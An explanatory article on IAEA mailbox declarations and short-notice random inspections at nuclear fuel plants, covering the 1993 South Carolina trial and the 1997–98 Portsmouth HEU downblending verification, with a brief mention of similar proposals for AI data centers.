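# Mailbox declarations and short-notice random inspections: from nuclear fuel plants to AI data centers

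## How a sealed declaration and a surprise visit work together

Mailbox declarations and short-notice random inspections together let inspectors check what passes through a nuclear plant without staying there all year. Each day the operator records what has arrived and what the plant has made, and puts the record in a "mailbox" where it can't be changed later, such as a sealed computer or an email address that the inspectors control. The operator does this without knowing whether anyone will come to check. On a few randomly chosen dates, inspectors arrive with little or no warning, open the mailbox, and measure a sample of the items to compare them with the entries. Safeguards specialists developed the method in the 1980s for uranium plants. Researchers have since proposed something similar for the chips and workloads of AI data centers.

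### What the inspectors are looking for

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material under their control. Under these agreements, the agency tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). "Diversion" means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for a bomb or for unknown purposes. Inspectors use mailbox declarations and surprise visits at fuel plants mainly to catch diversion.

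The agency plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out the making of a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. This is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU, 20% uranium-235 or more) and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium (LEU), the usual material of power reactor fuel. LEU would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, which takes time, so the agency sets a longer deadline for detection. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, give the goal as detection within a year for LEU and within a month for HEU.

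The basic tool is bookkeeping. About once a year the operator takes stock of all the nuclear material in the plant. This is the physical inventory, and the time from one stocktaking to the next is the material balance period. Inspectors verify the inventory and then look at what the books imply for the period:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

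In a store of intact items the answer should be zero. In a plant that handles loose powder it usually isn't, because every measurement has some error and material clings to pipes and filters.

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they sort similar items into strata (feed cylinders in one, finished fuel assemblies in another) and draw a random sample from each. Many of their measurements use non-destructive assay (NDA), which detects an item's gamma rays or neutrons from outside, without removing any material.

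### From cylinder to fuel assembly

A fuel fabrication plant commonly receives its uranium as uranium hexafluoride in large cylinders. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) describes how the plant makes this into fuel. Workers heat a cylinder until the hexafluoride vaporises, and steam and hydrogen in a rotary kiln turn the vapour into uranium dioxide powder. Presses shape the powder into pellets, a furnace hardens them and a grinder brings them to size. A fuel rod is a stack of pellets in a pressurised metal tube, and the rods are bundled into fuel assemblies for the reactor.

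The cylinders and assemblies at the two ends of this line are easy to count because they are large and have serial numbers. In between, the uranium is loose. Grinding produces scrap, some of which goes back into the process, and residues build up inside the equipment. If someone took a bucket's worth of powder a little at a time, the loss could pass for measurement error, while a missing cylinder would leave a visible gap on the storage pad.

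*Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981), a Pacific Northwest Laboratory study, models plants that process 200, 400 and 600 tons of uranium a year into fuel enriched to 3%. To obtain 75 kg of uranium-235, a diverter would need 2,500 kg of this uranium, the amount in 862 fuel rods or in less than two full feed cylinders. Those rods are about 1.25% of the 68,275 that the smallest plant makes in a year, but only 0.42% of the 204,825 that the largest makes.

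The books alone won't reveal a loss of 2,500 kg. Reardon and colleagues gave their operators instruments that roughly met international standards, and the ordinary error in the 600-ton plant's balance still had a standard deviation of 1,781 kg. The loss would be 1.4 standard deviations from zero, well within what an honest operator might report in an unlucky year.

### Goods that come and go between visits

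Inspectors can check the opening and closing inventories in the balance equation at a stocktaking, but they can't check the receipts and shipments in between that way. An assembly that leaves in April is gone by a December stocktaking, and the IAEA guide notes that flows through a fuel plant are often larger than the inventory in process. In the leaner of the 1981 models, the stock on hand at any time was a third of a year's throughput. If nobody checks the flow, an operator can ship assemblies full of natural uranium, record them as enriched fuel, and keep the enriched material, and the equation will still balance.

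So inspectors have to verify the product at some point on its way out. Reardon and colleagues compared three places to do this. The table gives the chance that verification at each place would detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 at the leaner plants.

| What inspectors measure | Assumed measurement error | 200-ton plant | 400-ton plant | 600-ton plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets, before loading into rods | 0.1% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 26.5% |
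| Finished rods | 0.5% | 67.2% | 19.4% | 11.3% |
| Finished assemblies | 1% | 31.8% | 9.3% | 6.4% |

Pellets are the best items to inspect because inspectors can measure them about as well as the operator can. But an inspector at the loading station sees only the pellets that pass that day, and the operator can still swap the contents of a rod afterwards. Finished assemblies are harder to measure but leave less opportunity for tampering, because the earlier production steps are complete and, if the inspection coincides with shipment, little time remains. In 1981 inspectors had no instrument that could measure the inner rods of an assembly. Los Alamos was developing one, a neutron detector that fits around the assembly like a collar, and inspectors now use such collars.

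The low figures for the big plants reflect an operator who removes a little material from each of many items. Only better measurement can solve that problem, whatever the inspection schedule. The 1981 numbers are rather encouraging for crude substitution, in which the operator replaces real rods with dummies. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 862 dummy rods, inspectors need to test 237 rods a year at the smallest plant and 711 at the largest. With a portable detector that tests four rods an hour, the work at the largest plant would take about two days a month.

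Measuring the rods takes fairly little effort. Being there at the right times is harder, because a sample of 711 rods represents the year's production only if every rod had a chance of being selected. In the leaner model plants, a rod spent about 11 days in storage before it went into an assembly. Inspectors on a fixed schedule would have to come every 11 days, or some 33 times a year, to leave no gaps, and that covers only the rods at one plant. Reardon and colleagues judged that the agency did not have the resources for full flow verification at the rod loading station, and they expected visits once or twice a month. They estimated 134 to 193 inspector-days on site a year at the largest plant, against a permitted 316, so the legal limit on inspection effort wasn't the obstacle.

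Advance notice made diversion harder to detect. Suppose the operator of the 200-ton plant diverts 75 kg of uranium-235 from the start of the line over a year and makes up the weight with natural uranium. The average enrichment of the pellets falls from 3.00% to 2.96%, which NDA on finished rods would probably miss. Chemical analysis of a few pellets could detect the change. But if the operator has a week's warning, Reardon and colleagues point out, the pellets at the loading station on inspection day will actually be 3.00% enriched.

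### A suggestion for a centrifuge plant

The idea that eased this problem came from people working on uranium enrichment. From November 1980 to March 1983, the countries with centrifuge technology met with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree on how to inspect centrifuge plants. The project settled on intermittent visits, with an expected 12 to 15 a year outside the centrifuge halls for plants up to a certain size. It also held that inspectors should have the opportunity to verify cylinders before the operator fed them into the process or shipped them. But cylinders, like fuel assemblies, come and go between visits.

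Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, trace the remedy to a private communication from L. M. Brenner in 1983. Gordon and Sanborn (1984), of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, supplied the first theoretical analysis in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection*. They studied the centrifuge plant then planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant would send all its enriched product and leftover depleted uranium to American facilities that were not eligible for IAEA safeguards, so inspectors who missed a cylinder at Portsmouth could not check it at its destination.

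The operator declares the contents of each cylinder to the mailbox, then holds the cylinder on site for an agreed residence time before using or shipping it. Inspectors arrive on random dates and check some of the cylinders being held. The number of visits and the length of the wait needed can be calculated, and they trade off against each other. A longer wait lets inspectors come less often, but the operator needs more storage and makes deliveries more slowly. Fuel plants soon seemed well suited to the scheme too, and the IAEA tried it at one in South Carolina in 1993.

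### When a sample can speak for the whole flow

Statisticians can infer from a sample to a population only if nobody has interfered with the draw. Fishbone and colleagues set out what that requires of a plant:

- Every item in the population must be available for selection.
- The operator must declare the contents of items before knowing which ones inspectors will verify.
- The operator must not alter an item after learning that inspectors have chosen it and before they verify it.

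Residence time and random dates together provide availability. Possible inspection dates must come often enough that each item is in storage on at least one of them. Inspectors don't need to visit every few days, because they draw only a handful of actual dates from the possible ones. The mailbox provides the prior declaration, and inspectors rely on seals and on moving quickly to guard against alteration.

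A hypothetical plant finishes one batch of four fuel assemblies a day, and each batch is numbered by the day it is finished. The operator declares each batch to the mailbox that same day and keeps it in storage for three days, counting the day of completion. On day 13 the store holds batches 11, 12 and 13. (Fishbone and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a similar run of fifteen daily batches.) Now the operator makes batch 12 from natural uranium, declares it as ordinary 3% fuel and keeps the enriched uranium. At the rod weights in the 1981 model, and with 264 rods per assembly, the four assemblies should have contained about 3,060 kg of enriched uranium, which is more than a significant quantity.

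Suppose inspectors make one visit on a random day in the first 15. Batch 12 is in storage on days 12, 13 and 14, so they have a 20% chance of arriving while it is there. If they then measure three of the twelve assemblies in the store, chosen at random, they have about a 75% chance of including at least one dummy. Together, these give a 15% chance of catching the diversion. That is low for a single visit, but there is no day on which the operator can move a false batch through the store without some risk of being caught.

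A fixed inspection schedule removes availability. If inspectors come on days 5, 10 and 15, they will see batches 3 to 5, 8 to 10 and 13 to 15, but the operator knows they will never see batch 12. Their chance of detection falls from 15% with one random visit to zero with three scheduled ones. This is why Fishbone and colleagues hold that random visits are significantly more effective than an equal number of scheduled visits that leave gaps, even where the probability of detection is small. A plant that ships its assemblies on the day it finishes them creates the same kind of gap, since most batches will be gone before an inspector could pick them.

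Without the mailbox, the failure is harder to notice. The operator writes the records only when the inspectors reach the gate on day 13. By then the operator knows which batches they can test, so it truthfully enters batch 12 as natural uranium for some special order, and the measurements agree. Batches 1 to 10 have already left, so the operator can falsify their entries. The inspectors find a perfect match and conclude that the rest of the records are equally good, when the only honest entries are the ones they could check. Demanding the records before naming the individual assemblies would not help much, because the visit itself shows the operator which batches can be tested. The operator therefore has to submit the entries before it knows that there will be a visit.

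Alteration is possible when inspectors choose assemblies on the first morning and return with the detector the next day. Overnight, the operator could move a serial number from a dummy to a genuine assembly, or borrow a genuine one from another site. Inspectors can make this much harder by putting a temporary seal on each assembly as they choose it.

The conditions support a conclusion only about the declared flow, because the mailbox contains only what the operator has put into it. Inspectors can catch an undeclared assembly if it is in the store when they visit, but undeclared material that enters and leaves between visits produces no false record for them to test. Boyer and colleagues note that the Hexapartite project did not address undeclared feed.

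### The right to arrive unannounced

Routine IAEA inspections normally come with notice. Paragraph 83 of INFCIRC/153, the agency's 1972 model for comprehensive agreements, sets the minimum at 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and one week for everything else. The minimum for an ordinary LEU fuel plant is therefore one week, the interval that worried Reardon and colleagues.

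Paragraph 84 makes the exception. As the IAEA glossary quotes it, the agency may, "as a supplementary measure", carry out "a portion of the routine inspections" without advance notification, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". Surprise visits can therefore supplement the announced ones but not replace them altogether. They also count as routine inspections, so they draw on the same capped allowance of inspector-days. Still, random selection was already in the standard text a decade before Brenner's suggestion, so nobody had to renegotiate a treaty to try it.

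The glossary defines an unannounced inspection as one with no advance notice, a short-notice inspection as one with less notice than paragraph 83 prescribes, and a random inspection as one held on a randomly chosen date. A short-notice random inspection combines the last two. The random date gives every batch a chance of being selected, and the short notice stops the operator from changing what inspectors will find. If the toy plant had a week's warning, even of a randomly chosen date, it could remove batch 12 from the store and have genuine fuel ready for the inspectors.

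Paragraph 84 covers only the inspectors' side of the arrangement. The parties agree on the waiting period, described in the IAEA guide as a "mutually agreed minimum retention time" before a plant may use the material it has received. An operator who accepts this wait gives up floor space and some freedom in scheduling.

National rules can delay inspectors at the gate. As of 2013, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation required plants to telephone the commission promptly whenever an IAEA representative arrived without advance notification. The plant had to keep the visitor out until the commission had confirmed their credentials. So even in an unannounced inspection, the operator can know that a check is coming some time before the inspector first sees the store.

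## The 1993 trial at a fuel fabrication plant in South Carolina

From March to August 1993, the IAEA tested mailbox declarations and surprise visits at a large working fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. The plant belonged to Westinghouse Electric and made reactor fuel assemblies from natural and low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. Fishbone and colleagues, who came from the agency, Brookhaven and Westinghouse, wanted to know whether the procedures would work in practice. Westinghouse staff filed declarations for six months, and inspectors visited eight times to check them.

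The agency had already tried random inspections at a General Electric fuel plant in 1989 and 1990. Sanborn and Lu write in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* that inspectors went there on randomly chosen dates with two hours' notice. They couldn't measure complete assemblies, so they measured fuel rods and followed them, as far as they could, into the assemblies. The agency had hoped to verify the whole flow through the plant, but concluded that it had failed because it hadn't put all the conditions for the method in place. Sanborn and Lu suggest that one missing condition was a mailbox.

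In Columbia the agency added the mailbox and dropped the two hours' notice. By agreement, it also limited inspections to incoming cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and outgoing finished assemblies, which made up by far the largest part of the transfers that its criteria required it to verify at a fuel plant. The test excluded powder, pellets, loose rods and scrap.

### A computer in an aluminium box

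The mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer, a Gateway 2000 with a 486 processor, inside a purpose-built box of anodised aluminium. The inspectors kept the box sealed. It had two openings, one for a floppy disk drive and one for the power and monitor cables. The keyboard stayed inside with the computer.

Each working day, Westinghouse staff switched on the computer, waited for a program to start automatically, and inserted a diskette with the latest data. They couldn't type on the computer, so they had no ordinary way to edit old entries. Each entry gave the plant's date for the event, and the computer added the date it received the entry. An operator could still report an event late, but comparing the two dates would reveal the delay.

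The plant also faxed the data to Vienna, so the agency had a second copy, out of the operator's reach, in case the computer failed or someone got into the box. Fishbone and colleagues report that both routes worked well.

Staff declared four kinds of event, which the team called births, changes, deaths and shipments. For each event, staff gave the date, the item's identification and its accounting data.

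| Event | Hexafluoride cylinder | Fuel assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Arrives at the plant | Leaves production as a finished assembly |
| Change | Staff amend its accounting data | Staff amend its accounting data |
| Death | Workers connect it to the process | Workers pack it |
| Shipment | Not used | Leaves the plant |

In the trial, an assembly's residence time ran from production to packing, even if the packed assembly then stayed on the site for a while. Presumably this is because inspectors can't readily get a detector around an assembly in its shipping container.

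Over the six months, the mailbox received about 2,700 transactions involving about 1,000 assemblies. That is nearly three per assembly, roughly matching one birth, one death and one shipment each. For assemblies produced after February, about 80% of the entries arrived one day after the event, and another 15% arrived three days after because nobody submitted data at weekends.

A birth declaration is useless if workers have already packed the assembly. That never happened in Columbia, but workers packed about ten assemblies, or 1%, on the same day as their birth declarations, which left inspectors hardly any time to check them.

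### From the gate to the neutron collar

The inspectors gave the plant no notice and took great care to keep the dates secret. They usually came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office, according to Fishbone and colleagues (1995). They asked for the plant's inventory list as soon as they arrived, and staff took an average of 75 minutes to produce it.

They also broke the seal on the aluminium box, took control of the keyboard and copied all the entries made since the last inspection. Then they closed and resealed the box.

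Software on a portable computer then calculated what the plant should be holding. It started from the inventory inspectors had established on their previous visit, added the births and subtracted the deaths. If the previous inventory was 150 assemblies, for example, and the mailbox showed 60 births and 50 deaths since then, the inspectors should now find 160. The software also picked out the items that were still within their planned residence time when the inspection began, and the inspectors chose a few of these at random.

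The inspectors took the mailbox inventory and the plant's list to the cylinder storage pad and the assembly store, accompanied by Westinghouse escorts. They counted the items, checked their identities and put temporary seals on the ones they had chosen to measure. They did most of the measuring after the first day, and a whole inspection lasted two or three days.

According to the mailbox data, the store held about 160 assemblies at an average visit, of which about 24 were still within the planned residence time. The inspectors identified these 24 by their tags and sometimes also by serial number. They then checked about three with a gamma-ray detector and about two with a neutron collar. The gamma-ray test was an "attributes" check, which gives a yes-or-no answer and will reveal a gross defect such as a complete dummy. The collar made a "variables" measurement, which measures the amount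 of uranium and can also reveal that part of it is missing.

Drawing the sample from 24 assemblies instead of all 160 probably made it more useful. The plant finished about 1,000 assemblies in six months and had 160 waiting at a time, so the average assembly must have stayed for about a month. If inspectors had sampled the whole store, most of the assemblies they measured would have been there for weeks, and a new assembly about to leave would have had little chance of selection.

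The three sources of information (the mailbox, the plant's list and the items on the floor) didn't always match. Some mismatches arose because the plant kept working while the inspectors counted, and others came from errors in the data or limitations in the software. Inspectors also couldn't reach some of the items. To resolve these problems, they examined the plant's source documents and asked Westinghouse staff for explanations. Fishbone and colleagues don't say how many discrepancies there were. That number would be useful because harmless mismatches make it easier for a dishonest operator to explain away one caused by cheating, and here the explanations came partly from the operator's own staff.

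The inspectors took about three hours on average after arriving to identify the assemblies they would verify, and on some visits they left this until the second day. Nobody could rebuild an assembly in three hours, and the operator could not change entries already in the mailbox. But the mailbox was usually a day behind the plant, so it couldn't show what workers had packed that morning. An operator with a dummy assembly in the store might use the time to pack it, then say it had been packed before the inspectors came. The inspectors would then have to rely on the packing records to determine when it was packed. This is a variant of the condition about altering items after the sample is chosen, because the operator acts before the choice but after learning that inspectors are on the site.

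### What five measurements could have caught

Fishbone and colleagues conclude that the mailbox and the surprise inspections are both "feasible and practical" at such a large plant. Staff at the busy factory made declarations on nearly every working day for half a year, and inspectors could arrive without warning and start work soon afterwards. When the IAEA later monitored the dilution of weapons-grade and other highly enriched uranium in Ohio, it asked for a mailbox as similar as possible to the one in Columbia (Aronson and Gordon, 2000, *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*).

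The trial didn't measure how often the scheme would catch a diversion. Fishbone and colleagues report no exercise in which Westinghouse hid dummy assemblies for the inspectors to find, which would have tested whether the instruments, the lists and the people using them could pick out a false item on a normal working day. Westinghouse was also a willing partner whose staff helped write up the results. A smooth inspection at a cooperative plant is some evidence that the logistics work, but very little evidence that inspectors would detect a diversion.

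The published numbers do allow a rough estimate. Suppose that an assembly at Columbia weighed about the same as one in the hypothetical plant described earlier. A diverter would need to replace four assemblies to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose too that the operator finishes all four dummies on the same day, declares them as ordinary fuel and leaves them in the store for the planned time. If inspectors arrive while they are there and measure five different assemblies out of 24, their chance of including at least one dummy is

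1 − (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 64%

Inspectors also have to visit during the dummies' residence time at the plant, which was planned as seven days until the end of June and four days after that. With a seven-day residence time, eight visits would cover assemblies from at most 56 of the trial's 184 days, or 30%. With a four-day residence time, they would cover at most 32 days, or 17%. If either instrument always detects a dummy, the overall chance of catching the four dummies would be about 19% with the seven-day residence time and 11% with the four-day one.

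Measuring all 24 assemblies on every visit would have raised the chance of detecting the dummies only from 19% to 30%, because on most days the dummies could have arrived and left without an inspector visiting. To raise it further, the agency would have had to visit more often or persuade the plant to hold its assemblies longer.

These figures are low, but the eight visits were never meant to be a complete inspection programme. Eight visits on a fixed schedule would have done worse, because some assemblies left the store within a day of completion, so inspectors would have had to come almost every day to see them all.

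### Assemblies that left early

The estimate above assumes that the dummies stay for the full residence time. In Columbia many genuine assemblies did not. The trial's organisers had planned for a minimum of seven days and later four, but the plant packed assemblies when its own operations required it. Fishbone and colleagues give the times that it achieved over the whole trial:

| Days from production to packing | Share of packed assemblies |
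|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.5% |
| 4 or fewer | about 20% |
| 7 or fewer | about 40% |

Some of these assemblies stayed for exactly the planned number of days and so met the target, but a large minority must have stayed less than the seven-day minimum. The average stay was long, so the plant evidently had room to keep assemblies for a week. The shortfall arose because some orders shipped quickly while others waited for a month or more.

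Sanborn and Lu make the problem sound smaller, calling the trial "largely successful" and saying that inspectors could not verify "a small percentage of the items" because these had left too soon. Both accounts can be right. The small percentage is consistent with the ten or so assemblies that workers packed on the day of their birth declaration, which inspectors had almost no chance to select. The other assemblies that left early spent some time in the store after their declaration, so inspectors could have selected them, but had fewer days to do so than the plan assumed.

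How this affects the first condition, that every item must be available for selection, depends on how the agency chooses its possible inspection dates. If inspectors might come on any day, an assembly that stays for two days still has some chance of selection. If the agency relies on the seven-day minimum and considers only one date a week, an assembly that stays for four days will miss that date three times out of seven. An operator that can work out the weekly date will also know on which days inspectors won't come.

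Late declarations shorten the time further, because inspectors can properly verify an assembly only once its declaration is in the mailbox. An assembly that the plant finished on a Friday and packed the following Tuesday had a residence time of four days, but if the plant declared it on Monday, inspectors had about one day to verify it.

It also matters who decides which assemblies leave early. Statisticians can correct for known differences in the chance of selection by giving more weight to the items in the sample that leave early. But that correction assumes that false items are no more likely than genuine ones to leave early, and a diverter would make sure that they were. In the example above, an operator who packed the four dummies after two days would reduce the time that eight visits could cover to 16 days out of 184, and the chance of detection from 19% to between 5% and 6%, even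 if the other assemblies stayed for a month.

Inspectors would also find it hard to object to early packing. Westinghouse had ordinary commercial reasons for it, and nothing in the published account suggests otherwise, but a dishonest plant would give the same reasons. As long as early packing is common and carries no penalty, a dummy assembly that leaves after two days looks like any other urgent order.

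This weakness wasn't a complete surprise. Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler (1991), three members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, had discussed in *Some Remarks Relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* how to modify the scheme's requirements for operating conditions other than those at the centrifuge plant for which Gordon and Sanborn had designed it. Sanborn and Lu credit them with pointing out that real plants might not achieve the residence times on which the detection probabilities depended, and note that the field trials confirmed this. Murphey and his co-authors also warned about substitution.

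### Longer waits, better forecasts or earlier declarations

The simplest remedy is to enforce the minimum. The plant would have to keep every assembly for seven days, even urgent ones, and any earlier departure would be a violation for inspectors to follow up. Westinghouse's operations had already proved incompatible with that rule, at least in the voluntary form used in the trial. The organisers cut the planned time to four days for July and August, though in practice the plant did not always keep to that either. A shorter period is easier for a plant to meet, but inspectors then need more frequent opportunities to visit.

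Planners could also accept that residence times vary and calculate with the real ones. Fishbone and colleagues suggest using the times achieved in Columbia to work out detection probabilities for different numbers of future visits. A companion study by Lu, Teichmann and Lu, *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations* (1994), uses realistic residence times and schedules of receipts and shipments to calculate the detection probability that inspectors could achieve with a given frequency and effort. This is better than assuming a seven-day wait that a plant won't observe. But the results are still calculations about a model plant, and past residence times are a poor guide to what an operator would do with a dummy.

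The third remedy is to have the operator declare its plans before it makes anything. The IAEA tried this at the ABB Atom fuel plant in Sweden in 1995 and 1996. According to Sanborn and Lu, the plant declared each week what it would do the following week. Inspectors could verify almost all the material in the plant, apart from scrap and waste, and could get into the process area within 30 minutes. They grouped the material by "project", meaning a fixed batch for a particular customer, and mostly took samples for laboratory analysis instead of using detectors.

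The residence-time problem disappeared because inspectors could check the customer's batch while the plant was still making it, and no longer had to catch a finished assembly in the few days before it was packed. But an operator might move material from one project to another to cover a loss, and the trial's budget was too small to give inspectors an adequate chance of finding defects. The inspectors and plant staff who wrote up the Swedish trial were still very optimistic. They judged that the approach was cost-effective and improved safeguards, and reported that the plant's operator favoured it.

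## The 1997–98 check on highly enriched uranium at Portsmouth, Ohio

From December 1997 to July 1998, the IAEA used a mailbox and surprise visits to check that the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Piketon, Ohio, was turning surplus HEU from American military programmes into LEU. The plant enriched uranium by pumping uranium hexafluoride gas through a long chain of porous barriers, known as a cascade. To dilute the HEU, a process called downblending, workers fed it into a pipe in the same cascade, where it mixed with a much larger stream of LEU.

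The inspectors were checking a disarmament claim, that a stated quantity of HEU had gone into the cascade and become LEU. They weren't looking for a diverted bomb's worth of material, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and had volunteered for the inspections. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Begins Monitoring of HEU Conversion from U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* reports that Energy Secretary Federico Peña said the monitoring would prove to other countries that the United States was keeping its promise to eliminate surplus material irreversibly. The United States paid the agency's costs. Some observers objected that the inspectors couldn't tell whether the HEU came from weapons, or stop the government from substituting HEU from its reserves. The Department of Energy replied that all of it came from defence stocks and was suitable for weapons, although some had never been in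 a warhead. The inspectors couldn't test this, because they had no evidence from before a cylinder reached the feed room.

They also started late. The United States proposed the experiment in April 1996, when it had 13.2 tonnes of HEU at Portsmouth to offer, but the two sides were still discussing procedures in September 1997. When the inspectors began work on 1 December, only 3.7 tonnes remained to check. At an average enrichment of about 70%, that material still contained roughly 2.6 tonnes of uranium-235, or about 100 significant quantities.

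### Why inspectors couldn't draw a balance

Aronson and Gordon explain why inspectors couldn't simply measure what went into the blending point and what came out. The HEU arrived through a 3-inch pipe at between 1 and 80 kg of uranium a day, while the LEU came through a 20-inch pipe at about 39,000 kg a day. No available instrument could measure the larger flow directly, so the plant had to calculate it. A 1% error in that calculation would be 390 kg a day. The plant blended 3.7 tonnes of HEU in about 228 days, an average of 16 kg a day, so the error would be about 24 times the flow the inspectors wanted to verify.

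They also could not work out the quantity of HEU from the change in enrichment, because the HEU raised the enrichment of the big stream by only about 1% of its existing value, for example from 7.8% to 7.9%.

So the inspectors gave up on a material balance and instead tried to verify how much HEU left the feed cylinders and whether all of it went to the blending point. The mailbox helped with the first task. For the second, they had to work out where 240 metres of pipe led, though most of it was hidden inside heated enclosures.

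### Declaring cylinders around the clock

The feed room had nine stations. At each one, workers connected a cylinder to the pipework and warmed it slightly, so that the solid hexafluoride inside turned to gas and flowed to the cascade. They did this at any hour, and inspectors could arrive at any time, so once-a-day declarations like those in South Carolina would often have been out of date. The IAEA therefore asked for a mailbox entry as soon as feasible after each connection or disconnection.

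A worker filled in a sheet with the cylinder's number, its station, the time and the weights, and faxed it to a control room nearby. The shift manager there typed the details into an ordinary computer, which saved them to a floppy disk, and then inserted the disk into the mailbox on the same table. Like the one in Columbia, the mailbox was a computer in a sealed aluminium box, and it ran much of the same software. The agency wanted as few changes as possible because every week of development left less HEU to verify. The budget for the job was $65,000.

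When someone switched on the mailbox, the screen showed the question "Are you an inspector?" Anyone who typed "Y" within a few seconds got control of the machine. Only a sealed plate over the keyboard socket prevented the operator from doing this. Inspectors broke the seal, plugged in the keyboard and typed "Y". If no answer came, the program copied the operator's disk and prompted the shift manager to switch off the machine.

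Portsmouth had only this one mailbox because the United States classified the cylinder data as confidential, so the plant couldn't fax a second copy to Vienna the way Westinghouse had.

The operator agreed to leave each cylinder connected for a minimum time, which depended on its diameter and on how much hexafluoride it held:

| Minimum residence time | 5-inch cylinder | 8-inch cylinder | 12-inch cylinder |
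|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | up to 3 kg | up to 3 kg | up to 6 kg |
| 42 hours | 3–7.5 kg | 3–9 kg | 6–15 kg |
| 66 hours | over 7.5 kg | 9–18 kg | 15–33 kg |
| 90 hours | – | 18–33 kg | 33–52 kg |
| 114 hours | – | 33–62 kg | 52–74 kg |
| 138 hours | – | over 62 kg | 74–110 kg |
| 162 hours | – | – | 110–149 kg |
| 186 hours | – | – | over 149 kg |

These times were probably easier to keep than the ones in Columbia. A finished fuel assembly takes up space while it waits for an inspector, but a connected cylinder is being emptied, and a fuller cylinder takes longer to empty. If workers had to remove a cylinder early, for instance because its valve had plugged, the shift manager could explain why in a note attached to the entry. The inspectors' software compared each actual stay with the agreed minimum and showed any shortfall.

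As in Columbia, the mailbox recorded when each entry arrived. Aronson and Gordon reproduce a sample listing of 24 connections and disconnections over six days in January 1998. Each day's entries all have the same arrival time, which means the shift manager saved them up and delivered them on one disk. The delay between an event and its entry ranged from 12 minutes to over six hours. If this week was typical, "near-real-time" entries arrived on the same day as the events they recorded.

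A delay of a few hours could still matter. On 23 January, workers disconnected two cylinders before 9 a.m., but the declaration didn't reach the mailbox until almost 3:30 p.m. Inspectors who came at noon would have expected to find both cylinders at their stations. In Columbia, they would have had to rely on the plant's paperwork to find out when the items had left, but in Ohio they also had instruments that recorded events in the feed room whether or not the operator reported them.

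### Scales, cameras and seals

Every feed station had a platform scale that the operator had installed to control the process. The IAEA connected the scales to its own sealed electronics, which collected the weights every ten seconds and stored them every half hour. Two cameras covered all nine stations and took pictures at set intervals, when something moved, and when the weight on any scale changed suddenly. Sandia National Laboratories supplied the video system, which it built from commercial technology that met the IAEA's criteria for tamper protection and data authentication, according to *Verification experiment on the downblending of high enriched uranium (HEU)* (1998).

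One cylinder in Aronson and Gordon's sample reports, number st0298, shows how the evidence fitted together. The operator declared that workers had connected it at 15:09 on 21 January, when it weighed 42,280 grams, and disconnected it at 09:15 on 25 January, when it weighed 26,320 grams. It had therefore stayed for 90 hours, against a minimum of 66. The software combined the weights with the purity and enrichment that the operator had declared for the contents:

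42,280 − 26,320 = 15,960 g of hexafluoride removed

15,960 × 67.30% = 10,741 g of uranium

10,741 × 96.61% = 10,377 g of uranium-235

If the operator had really removed only half of that hexafluoride, the scale record would show that the cylinder was still half full when it left. The operator could try to falsify the weight by interfering with the load on the scale, but the cameras were meant to catch this. The operator could also connect a pipe to the cylinder's second valve and drain some of the gas into another container. The weight would then fall as declared, but the extra pipe would appear in the pictures.

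The operator owned the scales, so inspectors could check them on a visit by choosing any four of the nine connected cylinders and having staff weigh them again on a separate scale. The inspectors tested that scale with the agency's own standard weights.

To check that the gas reached the right place, the inspectors also sealed the thirty closed valves that separated the feed pipe from every other route the HEU could have taken. Each valve had an ordinary metal seal and a loop of optical fibre. *Sealing of process valves for the HEU downblending verification experiment at Portsmouth* describes plastic fibres rated to 125 °C, with transmitters outside the hot enclosures that broadcast the state of each seal to two separate receiving stations.

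Seals on known valves would not reveal a branch that wasn't on the drawings, so on each inspection the inspectors could compare the pipe with its drawings at five randomly chosen places. They could also use pressure and vacuum tests to confirm that the 30 valves were shut, and compare the measured volume of the whole pipe system with the engineers' calculation. A hidden branch would have made the measured volume larger than the calculated one.

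### What only a visit could settle

The scales and cameras covered every cylinder, but neither could distinguish HEU from LEU. If the operator had filled a cylinder with LEU and declared it as HEU, the weights would have been right and the pictures normal. To detect this, inspectors had to hold a portable gamma-ray detector against the cylinder while it was still connected, which is why the residence times and random dates mattered.

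The agency made five short-notice inspections and two scheduled ones during the blending. It had apparently planned more. According to a December 1997 announcement available from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, the agency would make random "bi-weekly" visits until August. Visits every two weeks would have totalled about 16 by the end of the blending. Aronson and Gordon give no reason for the lower number.

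A surprise visit was unlikely to coincide with any particular cylinder's stay. If each visit counts as a single moment, five visits at random times in 228 days had about a 6% chance of finding a cylinder that stayed for 66 hours. The chance was under 2% for the shortest stay, 18 hours, and about 16% for the longest, 186 hours.

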